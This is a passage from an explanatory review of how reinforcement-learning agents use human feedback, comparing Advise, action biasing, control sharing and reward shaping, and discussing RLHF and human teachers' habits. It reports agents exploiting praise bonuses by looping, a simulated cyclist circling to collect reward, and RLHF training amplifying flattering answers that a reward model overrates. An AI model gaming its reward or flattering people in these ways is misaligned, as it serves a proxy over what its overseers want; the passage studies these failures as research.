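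In *The Actor-Advisor*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) work out two limiting cases. If the advice is uniform, the update is the ordinary one. If the advice leaves only one possible action, the update for that step is zero, since the agent had no choice to learn from. For advice in between, they rely on experiments and do not prove that learning converges.

Their most direct test of the method used a simulated robot that had to reach a charging station without falling off a table. A safety rule turned the robot away from the edge, and a second rule helped it line up with the charger. Robots that followed these rules learned better when the product was part of the policy than when the rules overrode the chosen action. The 2018 experiments are harder to interpret. In a large grid of rooms, 700 pieces of advice from a simulated teacher led to slightly better performance than 10,000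 punishments. But the advice named a door before the agent chose, while a punishment only marked the choice as wrong afterwards. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of what the teacher communicated from the effect of how the agent used it.

Designers can limit the strength of advice that may be wrong. In another experiment, an agent trained in one set of rooms advised a new agent in a slightly different set. Plisnier and colleagues added 1 to each of the adviser's probabilities, so an action that the adviser was certain about counted only twice as much as the others. A single label from a teacher with C = 0.67 has the same weight. The new agent learned much faster than one without advice, and it could ignore the adviser where the doors had moved.

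Another approach is to build the advice into the policy itself. Dagenais and David's agent fuses advice and policy as subjective-logic opinions before it starts exploring, then draws its actions from the merged policy, so the mismatch never arises. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) does something similar throughout training, for robots that learn from corrections without a reward. The method samples actions from the current policy, scores how well each one fits the correction, and combines the scores with the policy's probabilities to form a target for training the network. In one illustration, three updates with the same correction move most of the policy's probability into the range of actions that the teacher wanted. A Bayesian calculation would count each correction only once. Training repeatedly on the same correction makes the policy more certain than that correction justifies, which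 is more dangerous when the correction is wrong and there is no reward signal to correct the error.

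## Feedback as a label compared with feedback as a reward

Advise uses a label only when the agent chooses a move. Older methods convert the label into a number, and Griffith and colleagues tested Advise against three of them. In all three, the designer picks a value r_h, and the agent records +r_h for a "correct" label and −r_h for a "wrong" label in a table H(s, a). A second table, B(s, a), sets how much the feedback on action a in state s influences the agent. Its value rises by b whenever the teacher comments on that action and falls by d at every other time step.

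### Reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing

Reward shaping adds the points to the reward:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + B(s, a) · H(s, a)

Action biasing leaves the reward alone and adds the points to the Q-value at the moment of choice, so the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + B(s, a) · H(s, a)

In control sharing, the agent takes the action with the highest H with probability B, capped at 1, and otherwise chooses as it would without a teacher. This adds nothing to the agent's rewards or action values, so only the ranking of actions in H matters and the size of r_h has no effect.

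Suppose the teacher at the junction calls north "correct" once, with the settings that Griffith and colleagues used in Pac-Man (r_h = 100, b = 1 and d = 0.001). West's Q-value is 2.7 points above north's. Under action biasing, north leads by 97.3 points, so the agent goes north. Under control sharing, B is 1, so the agent also goes north, and its own estimates have almost no effect until B has fallen. Under reward shaping, the move north earns 100 extra points, which in ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.05 raises north's Q-value by about 5, enough to overtake west. The agent receives the bonus each time it repeats the move, and later updates pass part of it back to the squares that lead to the junction. Advise, with C = 0.8, raises north's probability from 0.10 to 0.31.

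Action biasing and control sharing come from Knox and Stone, who tried eight ways of combining a person's feedback with reward and found that these two consistently did best. Najar and Chetouani quote their conclusion that "the more a technique directly affects action selection, the better it does". Techniques did worse the more they changed the Q-value updates. One of the eight, Q-augmentation, takes the same sum as action biasing but uses it to modify the Q-function itself.

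### What goes wrong when praise becomes reward

To use the label "correct" as a reward, the designer has to decide how many points it is worth in a game where, for example, the agent loses 1 point per time step and earns 500 for a win. Griffith and colleagues tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points and kept the value with which the agent earned the most reward under a flawless teacher. For action biasing, that value was 100 in both games. In an agent that uses Boltzmann exploration with τ = 1.5, Advise would need about 48 net "correct" labels from a teacher with C = 0.8 to have the same effect as one 100-point bonus.

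A reward for praise can also make it worthwhile to go in circles. Suppose the teacher has called the step from square A to square B "correct", because B is closer to a pellet, and has never commented on the step back. If there is no ghost and the bonus doesn't fade, each round trip earns 100 points and loses 2. With γ = 0.99, shuttling between A and B forever is worth about 4,900 points, while a win ten steps away is worth about 452. Any bonus above about 11 points makes shuttling better than winning.

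If the teacher had also called the step back "wrong", the penalty would have cancelled the bonus almost exactly. This kind of loop yields a net reward when criticism is missing or mistaken, which is consistent with Griffith and colleagues' finding that their reward-shaping agents could fall into endless loops when feedback was infrequent or inconsistent. In Frogger this happened at every bonus above 1 point, so they had to use 1. In Pac-Man the agent moved back and forth between neighboring squares until the ghost came close and drove it away. Griffith and colleagues describe their own reward-shaping results as misleading for this reason.

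In the best-known case of this failure, which didn't involve a human teacher, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist in 1998 with extra reward for progress towards a goal. Bahrpeyma recounts that the cyclist learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward repeatedly.

Even without loops, adding up praise can favor the wrong path. If the teacher praises every move of two winning games, at 100 points a move, a ten-move win earns 400 more points than a six-move win. Whether favoring the longer win is a mistake depends on the task. Cederborg and colleagues contrast a task judged by its end state with a dance, which is judged by its steps. Rewarding each approved step makes sense in a dance, where approval of each step is close to the goal itself, but in Pac-Man the praise is only a hint about how to win.

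Treating feedback as a reward also double counts an action's consequences. A teacher who calls north "correct" has already considered where north leads, but the agent adds the praise it expects for all later moves. Knox and Stone found that human feedback worked better with a discount factor of zero, so that the agent considers only the feedback on its next action. The feedback then serves as an estimate of the action's value rather than as a reward.

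### Extra rewards that keep the best policy

Some extra rewards are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an extra reward keeps the optimal policy if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ, called the potential, can be any fixed function that gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the nearest pellet. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves back.

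The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Over an endless path, every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels, so if the potential is bounded, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. They lower the true value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action is still the best. For games that end, the potential of the final states has to be zero, or at least independent of the agent's actions.

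Suppose square A has a potential of 0 and square B a potential of 10. Moving from A to B adds 9.9 points. Moving back one step later subtracts 10 points, which discounting reduces to 9.9, so the round trip adds nothing.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other extra reward can make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several known failures of reward shaping to rewards that weren't potential-based. Ordinary labels aren't potential-based either. Whenever the agent returned to a state, the teacher would have to have taken back exactly what the agent had earned since leaving it, and silence or a single mistake would prevent this. Fading the feedback over time doesn't fix the problem. Bahrpeyma shows that even a valid potential-based reward loses its guarantee if the designer multiplies the whole reward by a shrinking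 weight w. The weight has to go inside the formula, as γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w′ is the weight at the next step.

Researchers have tried to convert arbitrary advice into a potential. One such method, dynamic potential-based advice, was supposed to preserve the optimal policy, but Bahrpeyma reports that others later showed that the proof of this was wrong.

The safe, potential-based form also limits what the extra reward can do. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose Q-values start at Φ(s). For many common ways of choosing actions, the two learners also behave identically. The extra reward therefore acts like a set of initial Q-values, which later experience overwrites, whereas Advise gives labels the same weight however much experience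 the learner gains.

The theorem is a weaker argument against reward shaping than it may appear, because other extra rewards can change the best policy but many of them don't. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the reward changes that leave the optimal policies intact. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct reward shaping, without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same. An engineer who can watch for loops and adjust the rewards may do well without that guarantee.

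The theorem does not directly favor Advise either. Bahrpeyma lists policy shaping among the methods that have experimental support but no formal guarantee. Policy shaping has the advantage of leaving the reward unchanged, so the Q-values still describe the original task and the designer can remove the labels later. Action biasing shares this advantage, so it is the more informative method to compare with Advise.

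### The 2013 experiments

Griffith and colleagues compared the four methods in the 5×5 Pac-Man game and in a version of Frogger on a 4×4 grid. The frog has to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards, and it can move in four directions or stay still. A crossing adds 500 points, a collision or a jump into the water subtracts 500, and each time step subtracts 1. A person labeled the optimal actions in every state beforehand, and a program then acted as the teacher, with chosen values of L and C. Each learning curve averages 500 runs of 300 games.

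The scores below are the difference in cumulative reward from plain Bayesian Q-learning, as a fraction of the maximum possible cumulative reward. A score of zero means the teacher made no difference, and a negative score means the agent would have done better without the teacher.

| Teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
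| L = 1, C = 1 | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

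The published paper is inconsistent about the last two teachers. In its results table, the column with −2.87 is headed "Reduced Consistency" but lists L = 0.1 and C = 1, which describe reduced frequency. The "Reduced Frequency" column has the opposite error. If the printed values of L and C were correct, Advise would have gained nothing from rare but flawless labels, and those labels would have ruined control sharing.

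The headings are almost certainly right and the printed values swapped, so the table above follows the headings. The paper's text cites the column with −2.87 as its most extreme example of reduced consistency. It also says that action biasing and reward shaping did about as well as Advise in two of the plotted cases, which is true only under this reading. The results also make more sense this way, because at C = 0.55 one label changes the odds by a factor of only 1.22, so Advise should gain little.

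Frequent, poor labels would also explain why control sharing collapsed. With a comment after every move, B soon reaches 1 and the agent follows the labels, 45% of which are wrong. It then has little chance to correct them from its own experience. Advise stayed close to the baseline because it gave these labels very little weight.

Advise had the highest average in six of the eight comparisons. With the flawless teacher, it led action biasing by 0.19 in Pac-Man and by 0.29 in Frogger. Action biasing had one clear win, in Pac-Man with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8. It also led in the last row, but by less than the standard deviation of either result. Griffith and colleagues attribute the clear win to the frequent labels. Action biasing gives feedback too much weight, but with this many labels the extra push towards the goal did no harm. This is consistent with another of their tests, in which overestimating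 C for the same teacher made Advise learn faster.

### How the right bonus depends on the teacher

A second experiment varied the bonus in action biasing, with r_h set to 0, 500 or 1,000. With L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, bonuses of 500 and 1,000 worked well in both games, as 100 had. With L = 1 and C = 0.55, a bonus of zero was best, and in Pac-Man a bonus of 1,000 made the agent perform far below the baseline. The designer therefore has to choose the bonus to suit the teacher's reliability as well as the game. Advise represents that reliability with C.

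A third experiment used the larger Frogger game, which has a 6×6 grid, four cars and 33,360 states. Griffith and colleagues ran Bayesian Q-learning 500 times for 50,000 games each and took the action with the highest value in each state as the right answer, instead of labeling the states by hand. The teacher had L = 0.5 and C = 0.8. Over 160 runs of 50,000 games, Advise again learned faster than plain Bayesian Q-learning, while the other three methods did about as well as the baseline.

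How quickly feedback faded probably explains most of this. With b = 1 and d = 0.001, a single label loses all its influence after 1,000 time steps. In a small game the agent returns to the same state many times within 1,000 steps, but with 33,360 states it often won't return before the label has lost its influence. Griffith and colleagues say that the rivals would need a higher B and a slower decay to do as well as they had in the small game. The experiment therefore shows that Advise didn't need retuning for the larger game, but it doesn't show how Advise would compare with retuned rivals.

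### How fair the comparison was

The first experiment has the same problem. Griffith and colleagues tuned the competing methods by hand for the flawless teacher, then used those settings for the other three. They acknowledge that different values might have worked better there. But Advise received the true value of C each time. A bonus of 100 points suits a teacher who is always right, and it unsurprisingly did damage at C = 0.55.

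The comparison using the flawless teacher is the fairest, because every method had suitable settings, and Advise performed best in both games. This is good evidence for Advise, although the conditions suited its model unusually well. The teacher's errors were independent, every state had a single correct action, and each label was matched to the move it judged. A harder test would have retuned the other methods for each teacher and required Advise to estimate C.

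One reviewer of the paper thought the two games were too easy. Another wanted to see feedback rates below 1%, since the lowest rate tested was 10%. A third argued that the gains were too small for the amount of information the teacher had to supply, because a teacher who knows the best action in every state could give demonstrations, and the agent could learn from them and play nearly optimally from the start. Griffith and colleagues replied that people can sometimes criticize play more easily than they can give a complete, optimal demonstration, and that they may not know what to do in every state. They added that a demonstration can be broken up into labels for Advise. The reply is reasonable for human teachers, but the experiments don't test that situation because the simulated teacher knew the best action in every state.

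### Is the net label count a value after all?

One reviewer objected that Advise also turns labels into values, because it counts them. Griffith and colleagues answered that the count Δ never enters the agent's estimates of future reward, its Q-values. This distinguishes Advise from reward shaping, in which praise changes the Q-values and its effect spreads to earlier states, but not from action biasing, which also leaves the Q-values unchanged.

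Under Boltzmann exploration, a label has the same effect as a bonus of τ · ln(C / (1 − C)) points. Action biasing would be the same as Advise if it used this bonus, never let it fade, and drew actions from the Boltzmann probabilities instead of always taking the highest total. The reviewer was therefore right that such a number exists. In the same reply, Griffith and colleagues call action biasing the method most similar to theirs in principle.

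The remaining difference is how the weight given to feedback is set. In action biasing, the designer has to find r_h, b and d by trial and error for each game and teacher. Advise derives the weight from how often the teacher is right, which has a meaning outside the game. A designer can estimate this accuracy from a sample of labels with known answers, but the sample wouldn't show that "correct" is worth 100 points. Griffith and colleagues say that knowing the true C wouldn't have helped to set the other methods' parameters. That is too pessimistic for r_h, since the formula above gives a bonus, at least for a Boltzmann agent.

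The experiments thus compare a weight derived from a model of the teacher with hand-tuned weights. They provide less evidence about whether feedback is actually a label or a value.

### When telling the agent what to do works better

Advise did worse in a later comparison with an agent that takes spoken instructions instead of feedback, which Samantha Krening and Karen Feigh describe in *Newtonian Action Advice*. If the person says "right", the agent moves right and keeps doing so for a set number of steps, much as a pushed object keeps moving until friction stops it. The agent remembers the instruction for each state it passes through and follows it again whenever it returns to that state. A new instruction for the same state replaces the old one. In states with no instruction, the agent uses Bayesian Q-learning.

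The task was a rescue game, Radiation World, in which the agent has to find an injured person and bring him to the exit while avoiding radiation. Krening and Feigh first used two simulated teachers that worked from the same list of recommended actions. One gave its agent instructions, while the other only labeled whether the policy-shaping agent's last move matched the list. The policy-shaping agent learned more slowly with labels on 98% of its moves than the other agent did with instructions on 20%.

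These inputs aren't equivalent, although Krening and Feigh say they are. If all four moves seem equally likely, a reliable instruction provides 2 bits of information, while a reliable label on a random move provides about 0.8. This difference alone can't explain the result, because labels on 98% of moves provide more bits in total than instructions on 20%. Timing and obedience probably matter too, since an instruction arrives before the agent makes a mistake and this agent always follows it, whereas Advise only changes the probabilities of its moves.

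Next, 24 people aged 18 to 62, none of them experts in machine learning, each trained both agents in random order, stopping when they were satisfied or wanted to stop. They rated the instruction-following agent as less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent, clearer in how it used their input, quicker to respond, and better at the task (p = 0.035). It also earned more reward, needed fewer steps and took less time to train. The number of comments or instructions people gave didn't differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.26).

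These results are strong evidence that people preferred one complete system to the other, but they can't show which part of the system made the difference. Participants used only four words with the instruction-following agent but could praise or criticize the policy-shaping agent however they liked. Software trained on film reviews then sorted their remarks into positive and negative, and any errors it made would have put policy shaping at a disadvantage. The study also isn't evidence for treating feedback as reward, because both agents used the person's input only to choose actions.

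The two methods also differ in whether the agent keeps following the person when the reward favours something else. Two simulated instructions, "down" and then "right", took the agent along the shortest path, next to the radiation, in 10 steps for 102 points. Four instructions took it around the radiation in 12 steps for 100 points, and it kept to that route in every game. In policy shaping, the reward can eventually outweigh the person's labels and lead the agent back to the shorter path. This is desirable if the person is there to speed up learning, but not if they want the task done in a particular way, as in a dance, because the agent ends up ignoring them.

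Permanent obedience can also make the final policy worse. When the simulated teacher gave instructions on 20% of steps and the agent followed each for five steps, the agent learned faster at first but ended up performing worse. It kept walking into walls because an old instruction still applied there and the teacher rarely corrected it. Krening and Feigh expect that a person would notice this at once and intervene, which seems likely, but only if someone is watching.

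### Reward models for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most widely used method of learning from people's judgements, turns those judgements into a reward. When developers apply RLHF to language models, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer y a score r(y). The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

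Training on the score alone could pull the model far away from sensible language. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from the starting policy π₀, the model as it was before this stage. The objective is

expected r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers that the new policy gives. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

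The best policy for this objective is a product:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

To see why, let Z be the total by which these probabilities are divided to make them add up to 1. Then r(y) equals β · ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β · ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*.

Advise multiplies the value-based policy π_R by exp(Δ · ln(C / (1 − C))), so the two formulas have the same form, with the starting policy in place of π_R and r/β in place of the weighted label count. Suppose the starting model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1, and the reward model scores the second 2 points higher. With β = 1, the second answer's probability relative to the first rises by a factor of about 7.4, which makes it slightly more likely than the first. With β = 0.1, the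 factor is about 485 million, and the starting model's preference hardly matters.

The parts of the product have different origins, however. In Advise, π_R comes from the agent's task rewards, and the labels are a second source of evidence about which action is best. In RLHF, π₀ reflects which answers the language model was already likely to give, and the model of human judgement supplies the whole reward. Bahrpeyma calls this reward replacement, as distinct from reward shaping. The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not apply here, because it concerns additions to an existing task reward, and RLHF has no separate task reward.

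In the basic form of RLHF, the reward model scores a complete answer once, which mostly removes the old problem of an agent going in circles to collect the same praise repeatedly. But the language model can still find answers that the reward model overrates. If the reward model scores flattering answers 3 points too high, then at β = 1 training makes them about 20 times as likely as they should be relative to other answers. Only their low probability under the starting model limits how often they appear. By contrast, a Pac-Man agent that follows a mistaken label into the ghost loses 500 points, and this loss counts against the label the next time the agent chooses.

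## How people give feedback, and where the model is wrong about them

In most of the experiments so far, the teacher was a program designed to make random mistakes. People praise moves out of kindness, withhold feedback for their own reasons, react late, and raise their standards as the learner improves. Advise doesn't account for any of these habits, so it might have failed with human teachers. In the main test with human teachers, however, people taught the agent better than a program did.

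### Twenty-six volunteers and one simulated teacher

Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers each play Pac-Man for five minutes and practise on one video. The volunteers then judged two five-minute videos, one of games on board 2 and the other of games on board 3. The experimenters had played these games, each until Pac-Man won or died. Volunteers pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Everyone judged the same moves, which would not have happened with a live agent, so any difference in the results had to come from the labels.

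A simulated teacher with a policy that always won judged the same videos. It labeled a move "correct" if its policy would have made that move and "wrong" if not. It gave no label if it had never encountered that state and move while learning its policy.

For each set of labels, agents learned from scratch for 1,000 games. The score is the average reward per game that an agent would have earned over those games if it had always taken its preferred move. Since every agent eventually masters these boards, the score mainly reflects how quickly the agent learns.

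| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Volunteers, instructed that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| Volunteers, instructed that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The simulated teacher raised the score by 18 points on each board, while the volunteers raised it by 36 and 59. Cederborg and colleagues had predicted that the simulated teacher would raise it more than the volunteers.

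The published margins of error for the volunteers, about 1 point on board 2 and 4 on board 3, are too small because they treat 780 learning runs as independent, although each volunteer's labels were used in 30 of them. Counting volunteers instead of runs gives margins of at most about 6 and 22 points, which the volunteers' leads of 18 and 41 points still exceed. The use of only one simulated teacher, built from a single winning policy, is a more serious weakness, because another winning policy might have produced better or worse labels.

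### Why the volunteers did better

Cederborg and colleagues found that the simulated teacher in Pac-Man had criticized winning moves because they differed from the move it would have made. This criticism was correct when only one move would escape the ghost, but in other situations it discouraged good alternatives that a person could approve of.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, which would have required a second simulated teacher that approved of every winning move. Sahni and colleagues later built such teachers, and their results only partly support the explanation. In the grid with two routes, where approving of both had slowed the agent down, it learned fastest from teachers who approved only of the safe route. A teacher who sticks to one route saves the agent from having to learn the other. Another simulated teacher praised whichever good move the agent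 had already tried most often. Its results fell between those of the teacher who approved of both routes and the one who approved only of the route beside the pits.

That advantage disappeared when the agent started from random squares, and Pac-Man may be closer to that case. The ghost turns at random, so the agent ends up in many different states whichever route it prefers, and a teacher who knows several good moves is more useful. This would reconcile the two studies, though neither tested it directly.

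People don't approve of every good route. In a study by Sahni and colleagues, 60% of the people giving feedback preferred to steer the agent away from the pits. This was also the best strategy in simulations where the agent always started from the same square.

The volunteers may also have had an advantage simply because they could judge any move in the videos, whereas the simulated teacher could not give feedback on moves it had never encountered.

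### What silence means

The volunteers gave no label for about 30% of the moves. Advise ignores these moves, which is correct only if the teacher is equally likely to comment on good moves and bad ones.

When Cederborg and colleagues kept the volunteers' original labels and also counted each silence as a "correct" label, the agent learned faster on both boards. They then told half of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the others that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same two videos again, mirrored left to right so that the games looked new. Even when the volunteers believed that silence meant disapproval, the agent learned better by treating it as approval.

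Treating silence as approval can help the agent even if people don't naturally use silence to approve, because it makes the agent imitate the player in the video. A "correct" label makes a filmed move more probable than an unfilmed one. The filmed moves were worth copying whatever the volunteers thought of them, since the experimenters sometimes won and a random player almost always dies. Cederborg and colleagues ran a control without any human judgement, in which they labeled either every filmed move "correct" or every filmed move "wrong". The agent learned significantly better when all the moves were labeled "correct".

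Cederborg and colleagues accept that this accounts for part of their result. The rule could do harm if the player were bad, as a live agent is at first.

The instructions also affected the explicit labels. Volunteers in the "silence means approval" group had to press "correct" only when they were sure that Pac-Man had made the best move. An agent that ignored silence lost the praise they held back, and its score fell to about the simulated teacher's level. Volunteers in the other group held back mild criticism, and the score hardly changed. Praise was probably the more useful label in videos of fairly good play. The new instructions always came last, so fatigue could have lowered both groups' scores, but it wouldn't explain the gap between them.

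### Learning each teacher's habits

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, treat silence as a third kind of label whose meaning depends on the teacher. If ε is the probability that the teacher misjudges an action, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the probabilities of silence after actions that seemed correct and wrong, then

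Pr(silence if the action is correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

Pr(silence if the action is wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, as Advise assumes, silence is equally likely after correct and wrong actions, so it carries no information. The teacher in the earlier example, who mostly gives praise, has ε = 0.2, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, and is silent after 26% of correct actions and 74% of wrong ones. One silence from this teacher divides the odds that an action is correct by about 2.8, compared with 4 for an explicit "wrong". If the teacher mostly criticizes instead, silence multiplies the odds by about 2.8.

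More than half the people in these studies mostly gave praise, so their silence was evidence against an action. This can be true alongside the Pac-Man result, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose 80% of the filmed moves were good, which is odds of 4 to 1. Silence from a teacher who mostly praises would lower the odds to 1.4 to 1, a probability of 58%. The move would still look better than an unfilmed one, which would be at 50%.

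Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms on this model. SABL assumes fixed values for μ⁺ and μ⁻, while I-SABL infers them. Once explicit labels have shown which action is right in one situation, I-SABL can use the record of which actions there received feedback. If the teacher praised the right action but ignored the wrong ones, silence in other situations probably means "wrong". I-SABL uses expectation-maximisation, as Yamagata and colleagues do to estimate C, but it keeps the error rate ε fixed.

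Human participants used only feedback to train a virtual dog to run towards rats approaching a cornfield from twelve points. In the first study, SABL learned the right response to all twelve in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that treated feedback as numerical reward. In the second, with members of dog-training forums, I-SABL did so in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Many participants gave up early. Only 71 of 126 in the first study and 26 of 43 in the second finished training even one dog, so the results come from the more patient teachers.

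Experiments with simulated trainers on a 15×15 grid show how much a wrong assumption about silence slows learning. The agent had to find out which of 192 policies the trainer was teaching. The table gives the average number of steps this took.

| Trainer's habit | Agent infers the habit | Agent assumes praise and criticism | Agent assumes mostly praise | Agent assumes mostly criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
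| Praise and criticism | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly praise | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
| Mostly criticism | 76 | 191 | usually failed | 51 |

Like Advise, an agent that assumes equal rates of praise and criticism gets no information from silence. It needed more than twice as many steps as I-SABL with the one-sided trainers, but it still learned. An agent with the opposite assumption about silence usually failed. Ignoring silence is therefore a reasonable default for an agent that doesn't know its teacher's habits.

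### When the habits change

I-SABL assumes that each teacher's habits stay the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, found that these habits can depend on the learner's skill. Their 60 participants watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into holes, and could push the arm to a different hole if it was making a mistake. Without corrections, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of trials for some participants and 75% for others. People tended to leave out necessary corrections with the worse robot and were more likely to make unnecessary ones with the better robot. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes.

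Fatigue may explain part of this, because pushing a robot arm takes more effort than pressing a key, and the worse-performing robot needed three times as many corrections. If labels follow the same pattern, the absence of criticism is least informative when the learner is a beginner.

People may also stay silent for several reasons. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. Some would have held back to let the robot explore, or because it had already mastered the task. One had run out of ideas and wrote, "I have reached the end of my wisdom". Participants only described what they would do, and might act differently with a live robot. Still, a model with a single probability of silence would not distinguish between these reasons.

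Designers could avoid the problem by requiring an answer, but people may then answer less carefully. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates in virtual reality beside a robot and judged whether it kept enough distance from others. One group answered a prompt after every third crate the robot delivered, while the other gave feedback whenever they wanted.

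People in the prompted group gave an average of 9.2 labels each, of which 93% were positive. People who weren't prompted gave 5.2, of which 78% were positive, and their labels better indicated how safe they later said they had felt. The experiment may exaggerate the difference. The prompt appeared just after a successful delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve. Also, the question was whether the distance was "sufficient", and an automatic stop had already ruled out collisions. Even so, a designer shouldn't assume that a prompted "correct" is as informative as a spontaneous one.

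### Praise as encouragement

People give more praise than the learner's performance justifies. In Thomaz and colleagues' kitchen experiment, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants already favored praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Several said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that others may have stopped criticizing because the robot didn't visibly react.

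Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, found a similar bias when they controlled the robot's performance. Fourteen people judged recordings of a robot arm, half showing successes and half showing clear failures. The average ratio of positive to negative labels was 1.71 when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cute one. The difference between the faces was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061), but people tended to favour positive labels with both.

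Advise can't represent this bias because it uses a single C for both kinds of label. Suppose a kind teacher calls good moves "correct" 90% of the time and bad moves "correct" 60% of the time. If half the moves are good, 65% of the labels are right, so 0.65 is a reasonable value for C. But ten labels for a bad move will typically be six "correct" and four "wrong", a net count of +2. Advise then calculates odds of about 3.4 to 1 that the move is good, and these odds tend to rise as the teacher gives more labels.

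A model with separate probabilities for good and bad moves gives the opposite result from the same ten labels. Each "correct" multiplies the odds that the move is good by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and each "wrong" divides them by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, which leaves odds of about 22 to 1 that the move is bad. With Advise, a good move would still overtake the bad one after ten labels of its own, since its net count would be about +8. But the agent has to try the good move first, and praise for the bad one makes that less likely.

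Giving teachers a separate button for encouragement can also help. Cederborg and colleagues cite an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal in which teachers with such a button used the feedback channel less often to motivate the learner.

### Standards that rise with the learner

A teacher may also praise an action because it is an improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did before. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed examples. In the first two rounds, the bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every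 dog took the detour.

Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, with punishments at one end and praise and treats at the other. The ratings for the first step of the final detour were:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was never the best one available, so a teacher who fitted the Advise model would usually have criticized it. But at least half the participants rewarded it when the dog had previously been bad. More labels from these people, or from others like them, would have strengthened the error. The experiment covered one step in a short session, so it doesn't show how far teachers' standards move during longer training.

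MacGlashan and colleagues propose that this kind of feedback resembles an advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average return from s under that policy. The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. Suppose that at the junction, going north is worth 10 points, east 6 and west 2, however often the agent chooses each direction.

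| The agent's usual move | Advantage of north | Advantage of east | Advantage of west |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | +8 | +4 | 0 |
| East | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| North | 0 | −4 | −8 |

A teacher who follows this table praises east while the agent still goes west, and criticizes east once the agent has learned to go north. The teacher praises north less as the agent adopts it, and eventually stops. A fixed label can't describe this teacher's feedback, because the right label for east depends on the rest of the agent's behaviour. Bahrpeyma adopts the same interpretation in 2026.

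### COACH and Advise

COACH, the learning algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues, uses feedback as an estimate of the advantage. If θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy and f for the feedback, the basic update is

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

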